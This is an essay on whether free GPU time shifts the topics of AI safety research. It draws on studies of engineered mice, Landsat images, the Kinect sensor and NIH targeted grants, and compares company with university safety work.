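**Engineered mice.** The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two techniques for genetically engineering mice. One made mice prone to cancer, and the other, Cre-lox, let researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont restricted how academics could use and share the mice until the late 1990s, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements with easier terms. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) compared how many later papers cited the original articles about these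 mice with how many cited articles about mice that the agreements didn't cover.

Research using the newly accessible mice increased, mainly because scientists explored a wider range of directions. According to Aghion's lecture slides at the Collège de France, the team looked for authors and institutions that had never cited the original article, and for keywords and journals new to research on that mouse. These are sensible signs of a new topic, though a new keyword can also come from applying a new method to an old question.

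Landsat is a NASA programme that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. The US government handed it to a private company in 1985, and users then paid $4,400 per image and could not share them. In 1995 the government took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A study of how three places had changed over time needed at least six images, so its minimum cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had the images.

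*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) matched about 24,000 papers to nearly 3,000 blocks of the Earth's surface, each the size of one Landsat image. It used as a comparison the blocks that had few usable images by 1985 because of clouds and technical faults, since cheaper images should matter less for them. After 1995, papers about the well-photographed blocks increased about threefold relative to the others, and highly cited papers about sixfold, though blocks averaged only 0.15 papers a year. Landsat papers also grew faster than other papers in earth and environmental science.

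Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited most. The field's topics changed largely because different people could take part. People who began using Landsat after 1995 tended to study neglected places near where they lived, and introduced new topics. Nagaraj and colleagues cite, for example, a paper on snails that spread disease in Sichuan, China.

**The Kinect sensor.** In November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox games console that cost about $150. Hackers soon got it to work with ordinary computers, which gave researchers a cheap way to track movement in three dimensions. Microsoft had designed it for games, so engineers could hardly have chosen their research expecting it to become a laboratory instrument.

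Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, followed researchers in computer science and electrical engineering and measured how far each person's later papers were from their earlier ones. The measure used topic modelling, which statistically infers a paper's subjects from its words. Researchers produced more after the Kinect arrived and moved further from their previous work. The effect was larger for those who hadn't worked on motion sensing before. Of the three studies, this is the best evidence that a tool can change what an individual studies, because it tracks the same people over time.

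All three studies found that easier access widened the range of research. But free GPU time differs from these tools in two ways that should weaken the effect:

| Resource | Does one group's use leave less for others? | Do reviewers choose who gets it? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered mice after the agreements | No, laboratories can breed more | No |
| Landsat images after 1995 | No, users can copy them | No |
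| Kinect sensors | Hardly, as shops sold millions | No |
| Released model checkpoints | No | No |
| Time on a shared cluster | Yes | Usually |

In the mouse and satellite-image cases, newcomers drove much of the change, and they didn't need anyone to approve their ideas first. A cluster that prefers professors with a record in safety research shuts out many of the people who would bring new questions. Released models such as Pythia and Olmo are much more like the Landsat images, because people can use them without getting a project approved. Publishing the results of one expensive training run may therefore widen the range of topics more than dividing the same GPU-hours among approved projects. This is still a prediction, and it could be wrong because a student who downloads a model also needs the skill to use it and usually a GPU.

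The effect on research topics also depends on how much of a project's expense and work the tool removes. A Kinect replaced specialised equipment and skills with something almost any laboratory could afford. A free GPU-hour covers only the computing for a training run, and the group still has to write the code and keep the job running.

### What it takes to move a scientist

A targeted grant is the closest parallel to a call for compute, since in both cases a funder names a subject and reviewers choose among applicants. The NIH, for example, sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million at a time for projects on a narrow subject, such as children's brain tumours. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied who applies for this money and what they do afterwards.

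*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) addresses the selection problem directly by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years, about as long as the funding lasted.

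Myers also used scientists' decisions about whether to apply for grants to estimate how much money it takes to get them to change direction. He measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier work, then calculated how much more money it took to attract scientists whose work was less similar. A scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30 percent change, which is a common size of change in the data. The journal version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), adds that targeted calls seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than repay the extra cost to the NIH. Because of this selection, simply comparing grant holders with everyone else would wrongly credit the grant with their productivity.

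Scientists mostly apply for money to do work close to what they already do, and similarity to their past work affected whether they applied far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Compute awards are small by this standard. The CAIS cluster cost about $44,000 per project in 2023. At October 2026 prices, $4 million would buy about 1.5 million H100-hours, slightly more than the largest award in Britain's open-access call. If AI researchers were as reluctant to change topics as biomedical scientists, free GPU time would lead almost none of them to do so.

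Machine learning researchers are probably less reluctant to change topics than biologists. A biologist may have spent years breeding a strain of mouse and learning how to handle it, while a machine learning researcher can start on a new model in an afternoon. The rise in foundation model papers over two years suggests that machine learning researchers can switch topics easily, at least when everyone else is switching too.

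A more basic difference is that Myers's figure is the price of persuading someone to leave work they prefer. A researcher who already wants to study pretraining but can't afford it needs no persuading, so a modest award could be enough to change her topic. Free compute should therefore have its largest effect on researchers whose preferred question is just beyond their budget, and very little effect on those who were happy with their old topic.

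### Comparing company and university safety research

Counting the topics of company and university safety papers could show that the two groups differ, but not that GPUs are the reason. Companies have far more GPUs than universities, but they also have unreleased models, products to protect and managers who decide what to publish. If, for example, 30 percent of company papers used reinforcement learning and only 10 percent of university papers did, the 20-point gap would include the effects of all these differences.

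The choice of categories could also change the answer. Attacks on language models, for instance, might count as safety in one study and computer security in another. Hao and colleagues sorted foundation model papers into domains that included security and explainable AI, which overlap with much of safety research. Security papers had a lower median GPU count, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Neither subject stood out as needing unusually large amounts of compute, so a shortage of GPUs gives academics no obvious reason to avoid either. (Only about a sixth of the papers reported a GPU count, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.)

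Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that public compute programmes favour interpretability, safety and security research because companies may do too little of it. But companies do publish on these subjects. Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope for interpretability, Anthropic worked on the data-poisoning study, and OpenAI tested whether alignment training carries over to harder tasks. Outside groups studied much the same subjects, and some used the CAIS cluster to study backdoors and lie detection.

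The two sides in these examples differed more in the material they could use. OpenAI and Anthropic could experiment on their own partly trained models, and a university with 1,000 free H100s still couldn't repeat those experiments on the same models. By contrast, Tice and colleagues could test the effect of pretraining text without a company's model, because a large allocation of GPU time let them train their own.

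Geodesic is also one of the few safety groups whose research topics can be seen both before and after a large compute award. Its founders took up pretraining when they had access to Isambard-AI, as one would expect if compute changes topics. But they moved to midtraining while they still had plenty of GPU time. One group is weak evidence, but in this case compute made it possible to study pretraining and did not keep the group working on it.

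### Other explanations for the same pattern

If a group's topic changes after it receives free compute, several other things may also have changed, most obviously the funder's priorities. For example, Schmidt Sciences' grants moved towards reasoning models while its offer of compute stayed the same.

Working with a company can also give academics both GPUs and new interests. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined about 9,000 AI papers with published code. Academics who worked without company co-authors had distinct practices. Mixed teams chose questions more like those of companies, and their papers and code were more successful. Chen and colleagues found that papers with company authors also reported more GPU capability. A link between GPU counts and commercial questions could therefore come from the partner's interests rather than the extra compute. Academics who already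 liked those questions may also have sought out company partners. Either way, GPU time from a charity or a government need not have the same effect as GPU time from a company.

Hiring by companies changes which topics universities study, even when individual researchers keep the same interests. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large companies recruited from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. If companies mostly recruit people who train large models, universities will publish less on that subject even if they have excellent computing clusters. Free compute might persuade a few of these people to stay, though CSET found that most academics didn't see compute as a major reason to leave.

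Researchers also choose topics that they can publish. One respondent to the CSET survey complained that "papers are often rejected on the grounds of limited experiments", and blamed the limits on a lack of compute. If reviewers do expect large experiments, a group with four GPUs has a reason to pick a subject where small ones are normal. A conference could reduce this effect by changing what reviewers expect, without providing more compute. The small citation advantage that Chen and colleagues found suggests that readers care less about experiment size than such reviewers do.

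Fashion may be a stronger influence than any of these, but it is harder to measure. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) draws on interviews with 12 machine learning researchers, one of whom compared neural networks to a newly discovered hammer that people were using on everything. The interviews are ten years old, and the sample wasn't representative. Still, a popular method can both attract researchers and justify buying GPUs, which would link compute to topics even if neither caused the other.

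Access to models is the explanation that matters most for safety research, because researchers so often get access to GPUs and models together. To separate the two effects, researchers need cases where only one changes. OpenAI's closure of its self-serve fine-tuning service is one such case, because it doesn't affect anyone's access to GPUs. Researchers could count the safety papers that fine-tune OpenAI's models before and after the closure, and compare them with papers that fine-tune open-weight models. If the same groups continue with the same questions on open-weight models, losing access changed only which models they use. If they move to other questions, access to OpenAI's models had been affecting their choice of topic. OpenAI gave months of notice, so some groups may already have switched, and a careful count would have to start before May 2026.
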